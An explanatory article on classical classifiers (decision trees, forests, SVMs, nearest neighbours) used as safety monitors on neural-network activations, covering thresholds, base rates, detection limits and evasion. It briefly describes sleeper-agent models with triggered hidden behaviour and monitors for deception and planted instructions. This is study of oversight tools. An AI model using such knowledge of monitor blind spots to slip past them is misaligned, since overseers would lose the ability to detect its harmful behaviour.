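# Decision trees, random forests and support vector machines as safety monitors on neural network activations

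## What it means to monitor a neural network from the inside

Activation monitoring means supervising a neural network by reading its internal calculations while it runs. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image or a typed request, into an output by passing numbers through many stages of arithmetic. A monitor is a second, much smaller program that takes some of those intermediate numbers and produces a score or an alarm. Researchers have built monitors for the vision systems of self-driving cars, to detect unfamiliar scenes that the network might misread. They have also built monitors for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to detect users who want help with a crime or models that deceive their users.

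Almost any method that learns to sort examples can serve as the monitor. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single number. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, and a support vector machine (SVM) fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Other classical learners include boosted trees (each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones), nearest-neighbour methods (which compare a new case with stored ones) and simple density models (which describe where ordinary cases usually lie). The alternatives are the linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, and the neural probe, which is a small neural network.

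### Layers, activations and tokens

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, define a network as a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and outputs a new list. Each entry is the value of one neuron, which typically computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The whole list that a layer produces for one input is an activation.

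Monitors look inside a network because its output alone doesn't show whether it is correct. While a car is driving, nobody can tell its software whether the pedestrian it reported is really there, so errors have to be detected indirectly, through a second sensor, the laws of physics, consistency from one frame to the next, or the network's own workings. The network's confidence score is a poor guide. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

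Language models add a complication, because text comes in pieces. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every layer produces one activation per token. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling operation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

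h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the layer's input and h″ is its output. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. It is a convenient place to read because one vector per token holds the accumulated result.

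A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 40,000 vectors, so someone has to choose which ones the monitor reads. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read only the last token of each prompt, because the relevant text has appeared by then. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their baseline methods did best there. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took a layer from the middle of the model and kept the vectors for all tokens. A probe then has to combine these, for example by averaging its scores or taking the highest. Reading only the last token gives one judgement per prompt, while a monitor that scores each token as it appears can react partway through an answer.

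The depth of the layer being monitored affects the choice of monitor. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image network. The classifier got 99% of validation images wrong on the raw pixels, but only 31% wrong after the last block of layers. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so the improvement came entirely from the network rearranging the information into a form that a weighted sum could use. Where that has happened, a tree or a forest can add little to a linear classifier. It could help more at layers where a weighted sum can't yet separate the classes well.

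### What the alarm does, and what it costs

A monitor usually outputs a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The system can then block the request, cut off the answer, refer the case to a slower and better check, or log it. Which of these it can do depends on when the monitor runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that runs monitors in two modes. An inline monitor runs as part of generation and can stop it before the next token, while an asynchronous monitor adds no delay but can only observe.

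A monitor can be less accurate if it refers exchanges for review instead of blocking them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a light classifier screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The light classifier can flag more traffic because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for the same purpose. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model for review.

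The main advantage of monitoring activations is that it takes little extra computation. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads everything the first one receives and writes. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the computation required. The network already computes its activations to produce its answer, so an activation monitor only adds the work of running a small classifier.

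The monitor's extra computation is small but measurable. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a neural probe of about 350,000 parameters to Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, and held back each token until its score was ready. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

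Reading activations also ties the monitor to one version of the network. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on how a specific checkpoint arranges its internal vectors, unlike a text filter, which works on prompts and outputs regardless of the model.

Activations don't always hold information that the text lacks. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original run, while others used the same model processing a copy of the conversation with the wording, formatting or system prompt changed. The original run helped consistently, but by at most 0.014 over the best of the altered copies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.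 For tasks like these, cost and speed are better reasons to use activation monitors than access to information missing from the text.

### A probe is a role, and a tree is an algorithm

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines a probe as a classifier that maps a network's intermediate representation to some property of interest. This definition allows any classification algorithm, so a random forest or an SVM that reads activations is a probe. Discussions of monitoring often treat "probes" and "classical machine learning" as separate families of method because of how the word was first used. Alain and Bengio used "probe" for the linear classifiers they attached to each layer, which they compared to thermometers because they take a reading without disturbing what they measure. Kantamneni and colleagues used five algorithms as probes on the same activations: logistic regression,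 logistic regression on a compressed version of the data, nearest neighbours, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, and an MLP.

Logistic regression falls on both sides of the supposed divide. It multiplies each of the numbers in an activation h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Statisticians used logistic regression long before deep learning, and it is also the standard way to fit a linear probe. This makes it the natural baseline for judging what a random forest, an SVM or a neural probe adds to a weighted sum of activations.

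Researchers who use probes to understand networks have a further reason to keep the probes simple. A flexible classifier may memorise its training examples or compute the property itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the network. Belinkov describes a test that involves shuffling the labels and measuring how well the probe still does. Non-linear probes tend to do suspiciously well on it. Even a probe that avoids both problems shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. That is enough for a safety monitor, since its job is detection, as Barez and colleagues note. But a monitor can't rely on memorised examples, because they won't recur.

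### With or without examples of the failure

Monitors also differ in the training data they need. A supervised monitor needs labelled examples of both classes, such as harmful and harmless requests or honest and deceptive answers. An anomaly detector needs only normal examples, and flags whatever differs from them. Trees and SVMs both come in supervised and anomaly-detection versions.

Anomaly detectors are most appealing when the failure is rare or has never happened, because there is little or nothing to label. Their alarms are less specific, since they detect only that an input is unlike the training data, not that it is dangerous. A harmless request in an unusual format can set the detector off, and a harmful one in ordinary wording can pass. A supervised monitor has a definite target, but its examples may cover only part of it. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives a small example.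 Its detector fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of normal prompts. Fitting the same method to harmful prompts instead separated the groups about equally well, but only after the scores were reversed. The harmful prompts were so varied that new ones looked less like the earlier harmful ones than normal prompts did.

Some monitors fall in between, using labelled data but not labels for the behaviour itself. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues took pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no, and used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a linear detector. The detector scored over 99% at picking out triggered behaviour, on the ranking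 measure defined below. However, the sleeper agents were artificial, and their activations on triggered and untriggered inputs were far apart, which made the task easier than it may be elsewhere.

### Counting the errors

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Moving the threshold trades one against the other. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on something outside the monitor, namely how common harm is. If π is the harmful share of all cases, then

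precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful requests gives the following results at two false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
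| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

Even the better setting produces eleven false alarms for every real one. That is far too many for a rule that bans users, but it may be acceptable for a filter in front of a second check, which would have to look at only about 1,100 requests out of a million.

Judging a monitor's alarms without considering how rare harmful cases are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. To avoid this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens, reports precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with 8% of cases harmful. It treats a monitor as informative only if it catches at least 75% of harmful cases with a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that catches exactly 75% needs a false positive rate of at most about 2.8% to reach that precision. If only 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, it would need a rate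 of at most about 0.003%.

Researchers more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold and does not change with the base rate, but for the same reasons it is a poor guide to deployment. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Their detector read logs of an agent's tool calls rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to activation monitors.

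*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that used an AI agent's activations to detect signs that the agent was about to obey planted instructions. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample is small, slightly below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but the monitor clearly ranked cases well without producing useful alarms.

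Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a false positive rate p at each check and examines a harmless task n times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided the checks are independent. At 5% per check, that chance is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real figure for a monitor that reads every token will be lower than the formula gives. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a token, a request or a whole session.

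### Four questions that decide the choice

Two monitors with the same detection rate can still differ in four ways that matter to their operators: readability, calibration, performance on new data and resistance to evasion. A monitor is readable if a person can follow why it raised an alarm and check the rule behind it. It is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 really are harmful. A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will be miscalibrated when only 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful, unless someone corrects its scores. Once deployed, a monitor may also face distribution shift, meaning that the data it meets in use differs from the data it learned from. Evasion is a harder test than ordinary distribution shift, because someone is deliberately changing the data to keep the score below the threshold.

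## How trees, forests and support vector machines divide activation space

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per neuron. Every monitor divides that space into a region where it raises an alarm and a region where it doesn't, but the possible shapes of these regions depend on the type of monitor. A linear probe has a single flat boundary, which can lie at any angle. A decision tree divides the space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and an SVM can have a curved boundary. Which shape works best depends largely on whether the network represents the relevant concept in a few neurons or many.

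### Growing a decision tree

Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, describe the usual way of growing a tree as greedy. The algorithm scores every available test, splits the examples using the best one, and repeats the procedure on each part. On activations, each test checks whether neuron j's value exceeds a threshold t. For each neuron, the algorithm sorts the training examples by value and tries the midpoint between each pair of adjacent values as t. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 neurons, there are about four million candidate tests for the first split.

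A good test leaves each side dominated by one class. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, which Tomita, Browne and colleagues (2015), in *Random Projection Forests*, define for a set of examples S as

I(S) = Σ f_k (1 − f_k)

where f_k is the share of the examples that belong to class k. With two classes this equals 2f(1 − f), where f is the harmful share. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. Suppose there are 100 training activations, half of them harmful, and two candidate tests.

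| Test | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Impurity after the split | Drop from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17 > 0.3 | 38 harmful, 2 harmless | 12 harmful, 48 harmless | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Neuron 902 > 1.1 | 30 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 30 harmless | 0.48 | 0.02 |

For neuron 17, the upper group has an impurity of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and the lower group has an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.23. The algorithm therefore picks neuron 17, then repeats the process separately on the 40 examples above the threshold and the 60 below it.

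The tree stops splitting a group when all its examples have the same label, when it has too few examples, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each final group, or leaf, takes the majority label of its examples. It can also give a score equal to the share of its examples that are harmful, which would be 0.95 for the upper group if the tree stopped there. Because the tests depend only on the order of the values, multiplying a neuron's values by ten changes only the threshold. The same rescaling can change the results of SVMs and nearest-neighbour methods, because they use distances.

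### Forests and boosting

A single deep tree is unstable because changing a few training examples can change the first test, and with it every test below. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) dealt with this by growing many different trees and having them vote. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original training set but drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and about a third are left out. At each node, the algorithm searches only a small random subset of the neurons. One of Breiman's settings would give 13 of the 4,096, while a common default today is the square root, or 64. Many programs average the trees' scores instead of counting votes. The examples left out of a tree's sample can also be used to test that tree, without a separate test set.

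The randomness matters because averaging helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved an upper bound on a forest's error:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, which for two classes is twice their average accuracy minus 1, and ρ is the average correlation between them. If the trees are right 70% of the time, s is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.05, the bound on the forest's error is 26%, and with 0.02 it is about 11%. Breiman calls the bound loose, but it shows the trade-off in searching fewer neurons per node, which makes the trees less alike but also weaker. Adding more trees doesn't cause overfitting, because the error approaches a limit.

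Boosting builds its trees in sequence. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, describe it as applying a weak classifier, one only slightly better than guessing, to repeatedly modified versions of the data. In gradient boosting, the version that programs such as XGBoost use, each new tree T_m tries to predict the errors that remain:

F_m(h) = F_{m−1}(h) + η T_m(h)

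F is the running total for an activation h, and the learning rate η is a small number that keeps any one tree from dominating. The sigmoid function, also used in logistic regression, converts F into a score between 0 and 1. If a harmful example currently scores 0.3, the next tree's target for it is +0.7. For a harmless example with the same score, the target is −0.3. The trees can be shallow because later trees correct the errors of earlier ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran XGBoost on language-model activations, they searched over 50 to 250 trees with depths of 2 to 5.

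Concentrating on errors is risky if some labels are wrong. Breiman changed 5% of the labels at random in nine small datasets and compared a forest with AdaBoost, an early boosting method that gives more weight to misclassified examples. On breast cancer data, AdaBoost's error rose by 43% and the forest's by 2%. The gap was much smaller on some other datasets, and newer boosting methods limit the weight of a single bad example. Still, labels such as "harmful" or "deceptive" are often disputable, which is a reason to try a forest as well.

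### Margins, kernels and neighbours

A linear SVM has the same form as a linear probe. It computes w·h + b and raises an alarm if the result is positive. The two differ in how their weights are chosen. If one flat boundary separates harmful from harmless examples, infinitely many usually do. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) choose the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the classes. When w and b are scaled so that the nearest harmful examples score +1 and the nearest harmless ones score −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the widest margin has the smallest ‖w‖.

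Real data rarely separate perfectly, so Cortes and Vapnik also allow violations at a price. In its now standard form, the soft-margin SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·h_i + b))

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. An example on the correct side with a score of 2 has zero loss. One on the correct side but inside the margin, at 0.4, has a loss of 0.6, and one on the wrong side, at −0.5, has a loss of 1.5. The constant C sets the weight of violations relative to the width of the margin. Logistic regression instead gives every example some loss, however far it is from the boundary.

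As a result, the SVM's solution depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. For separable data, Cortes and Vapnik show that the expected error on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound doesn't include the number of dimensions, which is encouraging for anyone fitting an SVM to thousands of neurons. In one of their applications, the ratio was as low as 0.03.

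To get a curved boundary, the SVM replaces the weighted sum over neurons with a weighted sum over support vectors:

score(h) = Σ α_i y_i K(h_i, h) + b

The kernel K measures how similar the new activation h is to the stored example h_i, and fitting the SVM determines the weights α_i. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(h_i, h) = exp(−γ‖h_i − h‖²), which equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance. Harmful support vectors raise the score of nearby activations, and harmless ones lower it. A large γ limits each support vector's influence to a small region, so the boundary can wind between individual examples, while a small γ spreads that influence and makes the boundary smoother. The SVM still fits a flat boundary, but in a space with many more dimensions, whose coordinates it never has to compute. A variant called the one-class SVM trains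 only on normal examples.

Nearest-neighbour methods need no fitting. The monitor stores the training activations, finds the k closest to the new one, and uses the share of those that are harmful as its score. With k = 10 and seven harmful neighbours, the score is 0.7. A small k captures local detail but is sensitive to mislabelled examples, while a large k averages over a wider area. The score also depends heavily on how distance is measured, and a neuron with unusually large values can dominate the distance unless the designer rescales the neurons first.

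### One neuron at a time, or all of them at once

Trees are at a disadvantage on many activations because each test uses a single neuron, while networks often spread a concept over many. A simple model shows how large this disadvantage can be. Suppose harmful and harmless activations are equally common, and each class follows a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions. Within each class, the neurons are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two classes lie 2 standard deviations apart, along a direction to which all neurons contribute equally.

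When two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, the best rule is linear, a result that Cortes and Vapnik trace to R. A. Fisher in 1936. Here that rule adds up the activations of all the neurons, each multiplied by the sign of the difference between its class means. Along this direction the classes form two bell curves with centres 2 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them is 1 standard deviation from each. The rule is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

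A test on one neuron does barely better than chance. The total distance of 2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each neuron, so the centres differ by only 2/√4096, or about 0.031, on each one. The best threshold is 1/64 of a standard deviation from each centre, so the test is right Φ(1/64), or 50.6%, of the time. A rule that uses k of the neurons can be right at most Φ(√k/64) of the time.

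| Neurons read | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 52.0% |
| 100 | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | 68.9% |
| 4,096 | 84.1% |

A tree of depth 10 may contain a thousand different neurons, but it tests at most ten of them for any one activation, so it can't exceed 52%. Choosing each neuron based on earlier results doesn't help, because all the neurons are equally informative. The tree also can't grow much deeper, because each level roughly halves the number of examples per node, and 10,000 training examples run out after about 13 levels.

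Forests and boosted trees do much better because they combine evidence from many neurons. In a forest with one single-test tree per neuron, where each tree is right 50.6% of the time, the majority vote is right about 79% of the time if every test points the right way. The remaining five-point gap arises because a yes-or-no test discards how far a value lies from the threshold.

Experiments on a smaller version of the problem show the same pattern. Revow (1996) describes Breiman's "twonorm" dataset, two Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, again with the difference spread evenly, but with the centres 4 standard deviations apart. The best possible rule misclassifies 2.3% of cases, and a single tree trained on 300 examples misclassified 22.1%. In Breiman's later paper, the individual trees had an error of 24.7% on this dataset, while the forest of 100 trees had 3.9%. Breiman also tried 1,000 on-off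 inputs, each only weakly informative, with ten classes and 1,000 training examples. The individual trees were wrong 60% of the time, but a forest of 2,000 trees was wrong only 2.8% of the time, against a theoretical minimum of 1.0%. A single tree's poor result on activations is therefore weak evidence of how a forest would perform.

The 84% figure for the linear rule assumes that someone already knows the right direction. With 1,000 training examples, chance makes the class averages on a given neuron differ by about 0.063, twice the true difference. A linear rule that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights would reach only about 67% with 1,000 examples, and about 80% with 10,000. A forest has the same problem, because it must learn which way each of its thousands of tests should point from the same noisy data.

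Real activations also violate the model's other assumptions. Neurons are correlated, so a linear probe can use some to cancel noise in others, and some neurons carry more of a concept than others. How evenly a concept is spread across neurons probably depends on which part of the network the monitor reads. In the residual stream, layers add whole vectors together, which doesn't favour individual coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues consider activations unlikely to have privileged dimensions, and found that probes performed poorly when given each coordinate's maximum over all tokens. Inside an MLP, however, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful.

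### Where a tree has the advantage

Trees earned their strong reputation on tabular data, which is a different kind of data from activations. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared forests and boosted trees with several neural networks on 45 datasets on topics such as house prices and credit, mostly with up to 10,000 training examples. The tree-based methods performed better, however long the search for good settings went on. Grinsztajn and colleagues then rotated the data at random, which replaces every column with a mixture of all the columns but leaves the distances between examples unchanged. On the rotated data, the neural networks performed better. Each original column had a meaning of its own, such as age or weight, and the rotation removed it.

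A concept spread over thousands of neurons resembles the rotated data. The benchmark also excluded datasets that look like activations: tables whose columns all measure the same kind of thing, tables with more than one column per ten examples, and tasks that logistic regression solved nearly as well as stronger methods. A set of 10,000 activations with 4,096 neurons has about four columns per ten examples. The success of trees on ordinary tables is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on raw activations.

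If a few neurons do carry the concept, a tree has the advantage. When the same two Gaussian classes differ on only one neuron, by the full 2 standard deviations, a single test reaches 84% accuracy, and a tree will easily find that neuron with 1,000 examples. The linear rule based on class averages still reaches only 67%, because it also gives weight to chance differences on the other 4,095 neurons. That rule treats all directions alike, as do RBF SVMs, nearest neighbours and logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that the number of examples any such learner needs grows, in the worst case, at least linearly with the number of irrelevant features. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights is a linear method that avoids this problem by driving most weights to zero, so a fair comparison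 with a tree should include it.

Trees can also represent rules that a weighted sum can't. If an alarm is right only when a neuron's activation is between 1 and 2, a tree can capture the rule with two tests, but a linear probe must misclassify either the higher or the lower values. Sharp thresholds seem to matter in tabular data. When Grinsztajn and colleagues slightly smoothed the training targets, tree-based methods lost much of their accuracy, while neural networks lost hardly any.

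Interactions between features are a less clear case. Consider the rule "A and not B", where A is a mention of a dangerous chemical and B is a sign that the text is a safety manual. If both features are either on or off, a linear probe can apply this rule by checking whether A − B exceeds 0.5. It fails when the strengths vary, because a very strong A can outweigh B, whereas a tree can suppress the alarm whenever B is present. No linear probe can represent the rule "exactly one of A and B". A greedy tree can also fail to learn it, because if all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce impurity, so the algorithm has no reason to start with either. An RBF SVM in those two dimensions would learn the rule easily.

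### Better directions for the tree to test

One remedy is to let each test use a weighted sum of several neurons. Such a test is called oblique because its boundary is at an angle to the axes. In two dimensions, an ordinary tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of small steps, while an oblique tree needs only one test. But good weights are hard to find. For n examples in d dimensions, Murthy and colleagues count at most n × d distinct single-neuron splits, few enough to try them all. For oblique splits, they count up to 2^d times the number of ways to choose d of the n examples. Finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

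Their program, OC1, searches for a good split, which may not be the best one. It starts with the best single-neuron test, adjusts one weight at a time, and makes random changes when those adjustments stop improving the split. By default it tries oblique tests only at nodes with at least twice as many examples as dimensions, because fewer examples are too few to determine the weights. With 4,096 neurons, a node needs at least 8,192 examples. A training set of 10,000 would allow an oblique test at the top of the tree, but an even split would leave 5,000 examples on each side, too few for any more oblique tests.

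Forests can also split on random combinations of inputs, which take less computation to find. Breiman's Forest-RC adds up three randomly chosen inputs with random weights and searches several such sums for the best split. On the twonorm dataset, this lowered the error of individual trees from 24.7% to 20.9%, but the forest's error only from 3.9% to 3.8%. When the signal is spread over 4,096 neurons, a test that combines three of them is right only 51.1% of the time, even with ideal weights. Tomita and colleagues list variants that use more of the data's structure, including forests that split along principal components or fit a linear classifier at every node. They also warn that when many of the inputs are noise, random combinations of all the inputs do worse than combinations of only a few.

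It is usually simpler to compute better features first and then grow an ordinary tree on them. The most direct feature is the output of a linear probe, w·h. A tree with this output as one of its columns can reproduce the probe with a single test and use further tests for exceptions or for combinations with other probes. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, need no labels and can reduce thousands of columns to a few dozen. However, a safety-relevant concept may account for little of the variance, and the reduction would then discard it.

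Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should suit trees in principle. Few are active at once, and each is supposed to represent one concept, so it is natural for a tree to split on whether a feature is active. There can be up to a million features, so Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the 16 or 128 whose averages differed most between the classes. The logistic regression they fitted to these had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations. They ran XGBoost only on raw activations, so we can't tell from their results whether trees benefit more from SAE features than linear probes do.

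The scores of other classifiers can also serve as features, as in *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026), where a random forest takes linear projections and the outputs of RBF SVMs as input. The first-stage classifiers have to score examples they weren't trained on, because scores on their own training data overstate their accuracy and would lead the forest to rely on them too much. Much of the detection happens in this first stage, so a fair test of the forest would compare it with logistic regression on the same features.

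### RBF kernels in thousands of dimensions

SVMs and nearest-neighbour methods use all the neurons at once, but in high dimensions the distances they rely on become nearly equal. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the squared distance between two activations averages 8,192 if they are from the same class and 8,196 if they are from different classes. Individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 181, far larger than the difference of 4. A random training example from the same class is closer than one from the other class only 50.7% of the time, so a handful of nearest neighbours would be almost useless here.

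Whether an RBF SVM works at all depends on γ. With γ = 1, the similarity between any two different activations is about e^−8192, which is effectively zero. The SVM can still fit its training data perfectly, because each stored example is similar only to itself, but every new activation gets the same score, b. A common starting value for γ is 1/(number of neurons × their variance), or 1/4096 here. The similarities between different activations are then all near e^−2, or 0.135, and typically differ from that by about 4%.

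At that setting the SVM is close to linear. The RBF kernel is a product of three factors:

K(h_i, h) = exp(−γ‖h_i‖²) × exp(−γ‖h‖²) × exp(2γ h_i·h)

The lengths of the activations are nearly constant in this example, so the first two factors are too. The third factor has a small exponent, so it is approximately 1 + 2γ h_i·h. The score is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, which a linear SVM would have produced with far less computation.

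The neurons in real activations are correlated, so the activations vary mainly along a smaller number of directions and the distances between them differ more. An RBF kernel can then be useful, particularly if harmful activations form several clusters or a pocket surrounded by harmless ones. The designer still has to choose γ and C by testing a range of values on held-out data. Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions first often makes the distances more informative. If the best γ is very small, a linear SVM will probably do as well.

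### Run-time and memory

The computing resources needed to run these learners differ by a factor of millions. The figures below are for one activation of 4,096 neurons and assume typical learner sizes and four bytes per number.

| Monitor | Work per activation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or linear SVM | 4,096 multiplications | 16 kilobytes |
| One tree, depth 10 | 10 comparisons | about 12 kilobytes |
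| Boosted trees, 250 of depth 5 | 1,250 comparisons | about 0.1 megabytes |
| Forest, 500 trees of depth 10 | 5,000 comparisons | about 6 megabytes |
| RBF SVM, 2,000 support vectors | 8 million multiplications | 33 megabytes |
| Nearest neighbours, 10,000 stored examples | 41 million multiplications | 164 megabytes |

A language model with nine billion parameters does roughly nine billion multiplications per token, so even the nearest-neighbour monitor adds less than 0.5% to the computation. The added computation becomes noticeable when the monitor runs on every token at several layers. An RBF SVM gets slower as its number of support vectors grows, and that number tends to rise with the size of the training set and the overlap between the classes. A linear SVM does not slow down in this way because its support vectors are combined into a single weight vector after training.

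Operation counts somewhat understate how long a forest takes to run. The processors that run neural networks are built for large, regular multiplications, while each step through a tree depends on the result of the previous step and may jump to a distant place in memory. Tomita and colleagues describe forest packing, which stores nodes that are likely to follow each other side by side and works through several trees in turn. Merging duplicate leaves also halves the memory. The usual alternative, processing many inputs as a batch, raises the number of activations processed per second but increases the delay for each one, a drawback for a monitor that must decide before the next token appears.

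The methods rank differently in how much computation training takes. Forests are easy to train because the trees are independent of each other and each node searches few neurons. A kernel SVM compares every training example with every other, which for 10,000 examples means 100 million similarities, or 400 megabytes if the program stores them all. Cortes and Vapnik reduced this by solving the problem in portions. They kept only the support vectors from each portion and added new examples that violated the margin.

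## Decision-tree rules over neurons

Every path through a decision tree is a rule that can be used without the rest of the tree. For example, a tree trained on activations might contain the path "neuron 17 is above 0.3 and neuron 40 is at most 1.2, so raise an alarm". Researchers at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere extract the paths that made no mistakes on the training data, then try to prove that the network can never break them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues introduced this method in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In *Prophecy* (2025), Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman turned it into a finished tool and tried it on a much larger model.

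### From a tree to a rule

The method needs a trained network, a set of inputs and an output property, which is a statement about the network's output that is true or false for each input. Examples are "the network answers 5" and, if the correct answers are known, "the network's answer is correct". The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the network on every input and record the activation at a chosen layer.
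2. Label each activation by whether the output property held.
3. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the labelled activations.
4. Keep each path that ends in a pure leaf, where all the training examples have the same label, as a rule of the form "if these neurons, then this output". Discard the other paths.
5. Measure each rule's precision and recall on held-out inputs.
6. Take the rule that covers the most training examples and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists.

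In 2019 the trees tested only whether each neuron was on (above zero) or off. Prophecy can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold in each test.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrated the method in 2019 with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Neuron A computes x₁ − x₂ and neuron B computes x₁ + x₂, and both replace negative results with zero. Later layers turn these two values into scores for two classes.

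| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Does the network choose class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The method discards the path "A on, B on" because it ends in a mixed leaf. The path "A on, B off" ends in a pure leaf and gives a rule for class 1. This rule always holds, because when B is zero the scores for the two classes are A/2 and −A/2.

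The shorter rule "B off" fits all five inputs equally well, and a tree that minimises Gini impurity would test B first. But the rule fails for the input (−1, 0), where both neurons are off and both scores are zero, so the network doesn't prefer class 1. None of the five inputs is a counterexample, but a solver would find one.

### What a proof covers

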